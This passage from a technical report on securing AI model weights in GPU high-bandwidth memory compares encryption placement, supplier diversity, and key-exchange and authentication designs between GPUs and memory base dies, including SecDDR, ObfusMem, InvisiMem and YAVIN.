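### Whether three suppliers are safer than one

The rule about using several suppliers is the hardest to judge. It clearly makes sense for availability, because if sabotage disabled all of one maker's stacks, an operator who had bought equally from three makers would keep about two-thirds of its GPUs. NIST's guidance adds that a varied supply makes it harder for an adversary to identify and target the right source.

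For **secrecy**, the effect depends on where the encryption is. An AI company typically runs many copies of a model, and a thief needs only one. With encryption in the base die, an infiltrated maker could steal the weights from any copy that used its stacks. Suppose the chance that an agency has infiltrated any one maker is 2%, independently of the others. This figure is purely for illustration. The chance that at least one of three is compromised is

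1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%,

or almost three times the risk of using one. With GPU-side encryption, an infiltrated maker would get only ciphertext, so buying from all three would improve availability without adding much risk to secrecy.

An operator using base-die encryption could limit the damage from a dishonest memory maker by dividing the model. If one third of the weights always went on GPUs with SK hynix memory, another third on GPUs with Samsung memory and the rest on GPUs with Micron memory, one dishonest maker could reach only its own third. The division would have to be the same in every copy of the model, because a maker whose stacks held different parts in different copies could eventually collect them all.

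The three suppliers are also less independent than they look. TSMC said it was working with Micron, Samsung and SK hynix on HBM4, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build base dies for HBM4 memory* (2024). By HBM4E it could be making at least some base dies for all three. An agent at TSMC might then reach several makers' products, so the 2% chances in the example would no longer be independent. Similarly, if all three built a single Nvidia design, a flaw in that design would be in every stack. Adding Intel or Samsung as a foundry would reduce the dependence on TSMC but give the customer another company to trust.

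Thiergart and colleagues require connections between data centres to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, so that a thief has to defeat both. With the same 2% risk for each supplier, the chance that both are compromised is 0.04%. Using three memory makers side by side raises the risk instead, because a thief needs to compromise only one of them.

A GPU package could copy the data-centre rule by having the GPU encrypt the weights and the base die encrypt them again before storing them. Anyone who read the DRAM cells would then need to defeat both engines. Data crossing the interposer link, which is easier to reach, would still be protected only by the GPU's layer. If Nvidia designed both engines, the two layers wouldn't come from different suppliers.

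## How the GPU and the base die would share a key

A GPU that does all the encryption itself can generate a key and keep it on its own die. But link encryption, hidden addresses and SecDDR's masked tags, which protect the interposer link, work only if the GPU and each base die hold the same secret. The two chips usually come from different companies and have no shared secret when they first exchange signals.

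### Why the GPU can't just send a key

The link is encrypted because someone may be tapping it. The simplest way to share a key would be for the GPU to pick a random one at start-up and send it over the link to the base die, but the person tapping the link would record the key too. A 256-bit key takes 32 nanoseconds to cross one HBM4 data line.

Diffie–Hellman key exchange solves this problem. Each chip picks a secret number and sends only a value computed from it. In a toy version, both chips raise 2 to the power of their secret number and keep the remainder after dividing by 29 (written "mod 29"):

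- The GPU picks 5 and sends 2⁵ mod 29 = 3.
- The base die picks 12 and sends 2¹² mod 29 = 7.
- The GPU computes 7⁵ mod 29 = 16, and the base die computes 3¹² mod 29 = 16.

Both now have 16, which never crossed the link. A listener has only 3 and 7, and needs the 5 or the 12 to compute 16. Anyone can find those by trial when the numbers are this small, but real systems use numbers far too large for that.

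The exchange fails against an attacker who can change the messages. Suppose an attacker between the chips picks 10 and replaces both values with 2¹⁰ mod 29 = 9. The GPU then computes the key 9⁵ mod 29 = 5, and the base die computes the key 9¹² mod 29 = 24. The attacker can work out both keys, and neither chip can detect the change because the value it receives doesn't show who sent it.

Exploiting this inside an HBM4 package would be very hard. The two chips would hold different keys, so the attacker would have to decrypt and re-encrypt everything that passed between them, on 2,048 lines per stack, without disrupting the interface's fixed timing. If the design doesn't reject unsafe values, the attacker can avoid this work by replacing both exchanged values with 1. Both chips then compute the key 1, since any power of 1 is 1, and the attacker can go back to listening. A careful design rejects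 such values.

Plain Diffie–Hellman would therefore stop a probe that only listens, which is the most plausible attack on the link. It would not stop a rigged base die swapped in by someone in the supply chain, because that die would complete the exchange correctly and receive the key. In a sealed package, this is the main reason for the GPU to authenticate the base die.

### A handshake with certificates

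In SecDDR, the memory proves its identity during the exchange. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues designed the handshake for server memory modules. Applied to an HBM stack, it would go roughly like this:

1. During manufacture, each base die gets its own private key, which never leaves the die. The maker signs a **certificate** stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine base die.
2. At power-up, the GPU picks a secret number and sends its Diffie–Hellman value.
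3. The base die replies with its own value, its certificate and a signature that covers both values.
4. The GPU checks the certificate with the maker's public key, confirms that nobody has revoked it, and checks the signature.
5. Both chips compute the session key.
6. The GPU picks a starting value for the shared counters and sends it to the base die.
7. The GPU overwrites the memory with zeros.

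The signature should cover the GPU's value as well as the base die's. Otherwise, an attacker who learned one of the base die's temporary secrets could replay the matching signed value at every later startup.

SecDDR sends the starting count unencrypted. An attacker who alters it only makes the counters disagree, and the processor's next check fails. A design that encrypts all the data should be stricter, because if the counters disagree, the two chips could use the same pad for different blocks. Both chips could begin counting at zero, because the key is new at every start.

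An MI455X would run this handshake once for each of its twelve stacks, giving each a different session key. The circuits are tiny, with Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues estimating 0.02 mm² for the elliptic-curve arithmetic and 0.06 mm² for the hash function in a 45-nanometre process. Together they draw about 35 milliwatts, and the chip can turn them off after start-up. The procedure adds seconds to start-up, which hardly matters for a GPU that then runs for weeks.

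The handshake as described proves the base die's identity to the GPU, but not the GPU's identity to the base die. An attacker could exploit this by restarting the handshake while a model is still in memory. With link encryption alone, the DRAM holds plaintext, so a base die that accepted any partner would agree on a new key with a device posing as the GPU and send it the weights encrypted under that key. An impostor would skip clearing the memory, so the base die should erase it before accepting a new session. If the base die also encrypts stored data, it can get the same result instantly by discarding the storage key.

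### Agreeing on a key or sending one encrypted

InvisiMem uses a different method. According to the patent, *Trusted computing system with enhanced memory*, each memory unit has its own public and private keys. The processor generates the address key, the data key, the second-layer data key and the hash key, encrypts them with the memory unit's public key and sends them to the unit. The processor sets the counters in the same way.

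This stops a listener from reading the traffic at the time, but it makes the memory's private key much more valuable to a thief. A thief could record the start-up messages and the traffic that follows, then extract the private key from the discarded GPU two years later and use it to decrypt the start-up messages, get the four keys and read the whole recording. A recording of one full pass over the weights would be enough to recover all of them.

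In a signed Diffie–Hellman exchange, a chip uses its private key only to make signatures. The chips derive the session key from temporary numbers that they then erase, so someone who extracts the private key later can't use it to decrypt old traffic. Cryptographers call this forward secrecy. It helps protect model weights because an operator can't be sure what happens to a GPU after it leaves the building.

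### Who could cheat under ObfusMem's three options

All these schemes require the GPU to have good reason to believe that a public key belongs to a genuine base die. In ObfusMem, manufacturers burn a key pair into every chip, and the processor starts a Diffie–Hellman exchange to set up the session keys. Awad and colleagues consider three ways for the chips to get each other's public keys: trusting the system's integrator, using attestation, or generating keys at boot. The last column of the table is an inference about what each would mean for HBM.

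| Option | What the GPU relies on | Who could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the integrator | The package assembler gave each die the right public keys | The assembler, by entering the key of a rigged chip |
| Attestation | A certificate signed by the maker or a third party | Whoever controls the signing key, or anyone who has extracted a certified chip's private key |
| Keys generated at boot | Nobody tampering with the link at start-up | A swapped base die, or someone able to alter messages at any start |

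If the burned-in keys sign the ones generated at boot, the third option is equivalent to one of the other two. Without such a signature, it has the same weakness as plain Diffie–Hellman.

Relying on the package integrator may require the customer to trust the fewest additional parties, because the integrator is often TSMC, which the customer already trusts to make the GPU die. With attestation, the customer must also trust whoever issues the certificates, which for most stacks would be a memory maker.

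None of the three protects against a base die in which the maker has hidden a malicious circuit. A certificate shows who made the chip, and the maker would sign this chip's certificate as usual.

### Introducing the dies once, at assembly

Server memory modules can move between machines, so a processor must be able to check a module it has never been connected to. An HBM stack stays attached to one GPU for life, so the factory could pair the GPU with the base die once and record the pairing in fuses. The rest of this section is inference from how HBM packages are assembled, because SecDDR and ObfusMem don't cover this case in detail.

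The simplest form of pairing stores one secret in both dies. At each start, the chips exchange random numbers and compute

session key = MAC(pairing key, GPU's number ‖ base die's number)

Sharing the key this way requires no certificates or public-key arithmetic. Without the random numbers, the key would be the same after every restart, and if the counters also started again from the same value, the chips would reuse pads.

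A shared secret provides no forward secrecy, however. Anyone who extracted it from either die could recompute every past session key from the recorded random numbers. The factory's equipment might also keep a copy, unless the dies generated the secret between themselves.

A better option would be for the GPU to store a 32-byte hash, or fingerprint, of each base die's public key. The factory would check the makers' certificates once, under controlled conditions, and the chips would still run the signed handshake at every start. Fingerprints for twelve stacks take up 384 bytes and don't need to be secret.

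| | Shared secret from assembly | Certificate check at every start | Fingerprints from assembly, handshake at every start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term secret for the link on the GPU die | Yes | No | No |
| Recorded traffic after someone extracts a base die's secret | Readable | Still protected | Still protected |
| Where a secret from one stack is useful | That package | Any package that accepts the certificate | That package |
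| Revocation lists needed in use | No | Yes | No |
| Stack swapped after assembly | Rejected | Accepted if it has a valid certificate | Rejected |

Fingerprints make the package assembler responsible for getting the pairing right, and they add a step to production. A faulty fuse could also ruin an expensive package. Manufacturers wouldn't be able to replace a stack, but they normally can't anyway.

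### Storing the secret and what a stolen one is worth

The base die needs its own secret whether it uses certificates or either kind of pairing. *Securing Chiplet-Based Platforms*, a Semiconductor Engineering article promoting products from the chip-security company Rambus, lists three sources for a chip's identity. The chip can derive it from a physical unclonable function (PUF), generate it with its own random number generator, or receive it from outside.

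A secret loaded from outside the chip exists somewhere else first, such as on the tester's computer. If the chip generates its own key pair, only the public key has to leave the chip, and the maker can sign it. But the chip then needs permanent storage for the private key.

*COMA* (2019), a design for activating locked chips, points out that a foundry may not offer a suitable process for secure permanent storage, and that adding one raises the cost. TSMC and Samsung already use their logic processes to make processors that store keys, so this is probably less of a problem for their base dies than for one made in a memory company's own process. For packages with several dies side by side, *COMA* keeps the secure storage on one trusted chip that serves the others. In a GPU package, the GPU would be the obvious choice. It could hold the fingerprints and the list of revoked certificates, but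 not the secret that a base die uses to prove its identity.

A PUF could supply that secret without storing it. It measures manufacturing differences, such as small mismatches between transistors, that nobody can copy to another chip. The secret doesn't exist while the power is off, so it is harder to extract from a discarded part. But the measurements vary slightly with temperature, so the designer would need error correction to get the same key every time.

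An attacker who extracts the private key from one base die can build a chip that passes for that die. To benefit, they would have to get the false chip into a GPU package that will later hold valuable weights. Fingerprints stored in the GPU would prevent this in every package except the die's original one.

The attestation keys stolen in the TEE.fail attack were much more useful than a key from one base die would be, because they worked over a network, whereas a GPU only runs the memory handshake with chips on its own interposer. But if a maker put the same private key in every base die of a product line to save money, extracting it from one die would compromise them all.

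As with any dishonest base die, the false chip would get only addresses and ciphertext if the GPU kept the data key to itself.

### Certificates from three memory makers

Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues allow either the memory vendor or a third party to issue certificates. If SK hynix, Samsung and Micron each issued their own, a GPU would need three public keys to check them. An agency that obtained any one maker's signing key could certify a rigged base die, even for a package meant to contain another maker's stacks. The GPU company could limit this by recording in each GPU which maker supplied its memory. For NVHBM, Nvidia could issue the certificates itself, because it designs the base die.

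An industry-wide issuer would be convenient, but the GPU would still have to make the harder decision of which certified chips to trust. The UCIe Consortium, whose standard may connect future base dies to GPUs, has more than 130 members, including the three main HBM makers and CXMT, the company that received Samsung's stolen DRAM process. A GPU that accepted every member's certificates would accept a CXMT base die. The Rambus article also distinguishes "having an identity" from "being trusted". It proposes that one main security chip in each package apply a single policy to all the others on which issuers to accept and which certificates to reject. The other chips would have smaller security blocks to prove their identity and set up sessions. Rambus sells both kinds of block, but this division of work suits a GPU package because one chip already controls the package.

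**Revocation** is the weakest part of a certificate system for HBM. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues suggest storing certificates in encrypted memory and checking them periodically against revocation lists. A GPU has to get those lists through its host, which may belong to the attacker. The issuer's signature prevents the host from changing a list, but the host can keep supplying an old one. The GPU could refuse any list older than the newest it has received, but it would have to remember the newest list's date across restarts. In an isolated network like the one the SL5 draft describes, staff would have to bring the lists in by hand.

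Acting on a revocation is expensive too. The owner of a server can replace a revoked memory module, but a GPU with a revoked stack has to run without that stack or be scrapped. If a maker lost control of the keys for 10,000 base dies and each was in a different package, revoking them could affect 10,000 GPUs. Operators would be under strong pressure to keep using those GPUs. They may not find out about a theft, because a counterfeit chip with a stolen key would pass authentication. One sign would be the same certificate appearing in two packages, which a GPU maker could detect if attestation reports listed the identity of every stack.

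### What existing standards offer

The GPU and the base die could agree on a key using an existing standard, the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) from the industry group DMTF. SPDM lets one component request another's certificates, make it sign a random number and agree on a session key with it. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs already use SPDM to set up an encrypted session with the driver in a customer's protected virtual machine, but there the GPU answers the requests. With a base die, the GPU would make the requests, and the base die would need circuits or firmware to answer them.

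The GPU can also use SPDM to request signed measurements of any firmware the base die runs. These matter because a certificate identifies the chip but not the code running on it. *UCIe 3.0 Specification*, a white paper by the consortium's chair, Das Sharma, describes how one "director" chiplet can load firmware into the others at start-up. A base die that used this feature could run different code after every restart, so the GPU should check the code before agreeing on a key.

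The link standards provide less. The UCIe Consortium's slide deck *UCIe 2.0 Specification* (2024) says that "only access control security is defined" in that version, and presents this as part of the system for managing, testing and debugging chiplets. It also lists a root of trust, the part of a system on which other security checks depend. Das Sharma's list of additions in version 3.0 includes faster data rates, power savings and better management, but not link encryption or a way for chiplets to authenticate each other.

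A custom stack could fill this gap in two ways. UCIe can carry PCIe and CXL traffic, and both standards have their own link encryption, with SPDM for setting up the keys. A stack that used CXL over UCIe could in principle use CXL's link encryption. UCIe 3.0 chiplets can also request firmware updates using MCTP, a management protocol that carries SPDM messages in servers, so the dies may already have a route for the SPDM handshake.

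It is unclear whether the specification for standard HBM4 includes any way to identify a base die or agree on a key. JEDEC emphasises bandwidth, power efficiency and capacity in its announcement. The GPU and base die would also need a route for handshake messages, because HBM4's main interface carries DRAM commands and data, not packets.

The IEEE 1500 test port could provide one, if HBM4 still lets vendors define their own instructions for it, as the 2015 edition did. The port is slow, but a handshake is short. If the certificates, signature and key-exchange values came to 4 kilobytes, one serial output at 50 megabits per second would need

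4,096 bytes × 8 ÷ 50,000,000 bits per second ≈ 0.7 milliseconds.

Each memory maker could define its own instructions for the handshake, but a GPU company that buys from all three would then have to support three versions. That is a good reason to put the handshake in the standard.

### YAVIN

In YAVIN, a recent design, Fang and colleagues set up a shared key between a processor and memory that also computes. They treat the memory bus as hostile and both ends as trusted. The memory holds the key so that it can compute on the data, which is also the strongest reason to give an HBM base die a key.

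YAVIN replaces Diffie–Hellman with LightSaber, a method designed to withstand quantum computers. The memory derives a private key from a PUF in its DRAM cells and publishes the matching public key. The processor generates a random secret, encrypts it with the public key, and sends the result to the memory. The memory recovers the secret, and both sides turn it into a 128-bit session key for Ascon, a lightweight cipher that also produces authentication tags.

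The key exchange may need protection against quantum computers because a thief can record the handshake and the encrypted weights today and decrypt them later. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break an ordinary Diffie–Hellman exchange and reveal the session key. Whether that matters depends on how long the weights stay valuable.

Fang and colleagues simulated YAVIN on DDR3 and DDR4 memory. On DDR4, generating the memory's keys took 429 milliseconds and recovering the secret took another 670. The memory can generate its keys in advance. These times are long because YAVIN does its cryptography in the DRAM array, by opening several rows at once so that their charges combine. An HBM4 base die has ordinary logic, so it should be much faster. YAVIN's method of encrypting data would be too slow for HBM4. One DRAM bank took 6.34 seconds to encrypt a megabit with the faster version of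 Ascon, while an HBM4 stack can transfer about 16 million megabits in one second.

YAVIN's way of separating customers is more useful for HBM. Each customer sets up an independent channel with its own key, and each channel takes up about 9 kilobytes of memory. A rented GPU could similarly agree on a new key with every stack whenever the customer changed, without restarting.

If a PUF produces the same private key for the key exchange at every start, someone who later extracted that key could recover old session keys from recordings of earlier exchanges, as with InvisiMem. A base die could avoid this by using the PUF only for signatures and generating a temporary key pair for each exchange.

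YAVIN also doesn't verify whose public key the processor has received. Fang and colleagues assume that the memory was given an identity during manufacturing, which authenticates the first exchange. Without that identity, an attacker could substitute their own LightSaber public key, as the attacker in the Diffie–Hellman example substituted a 9.
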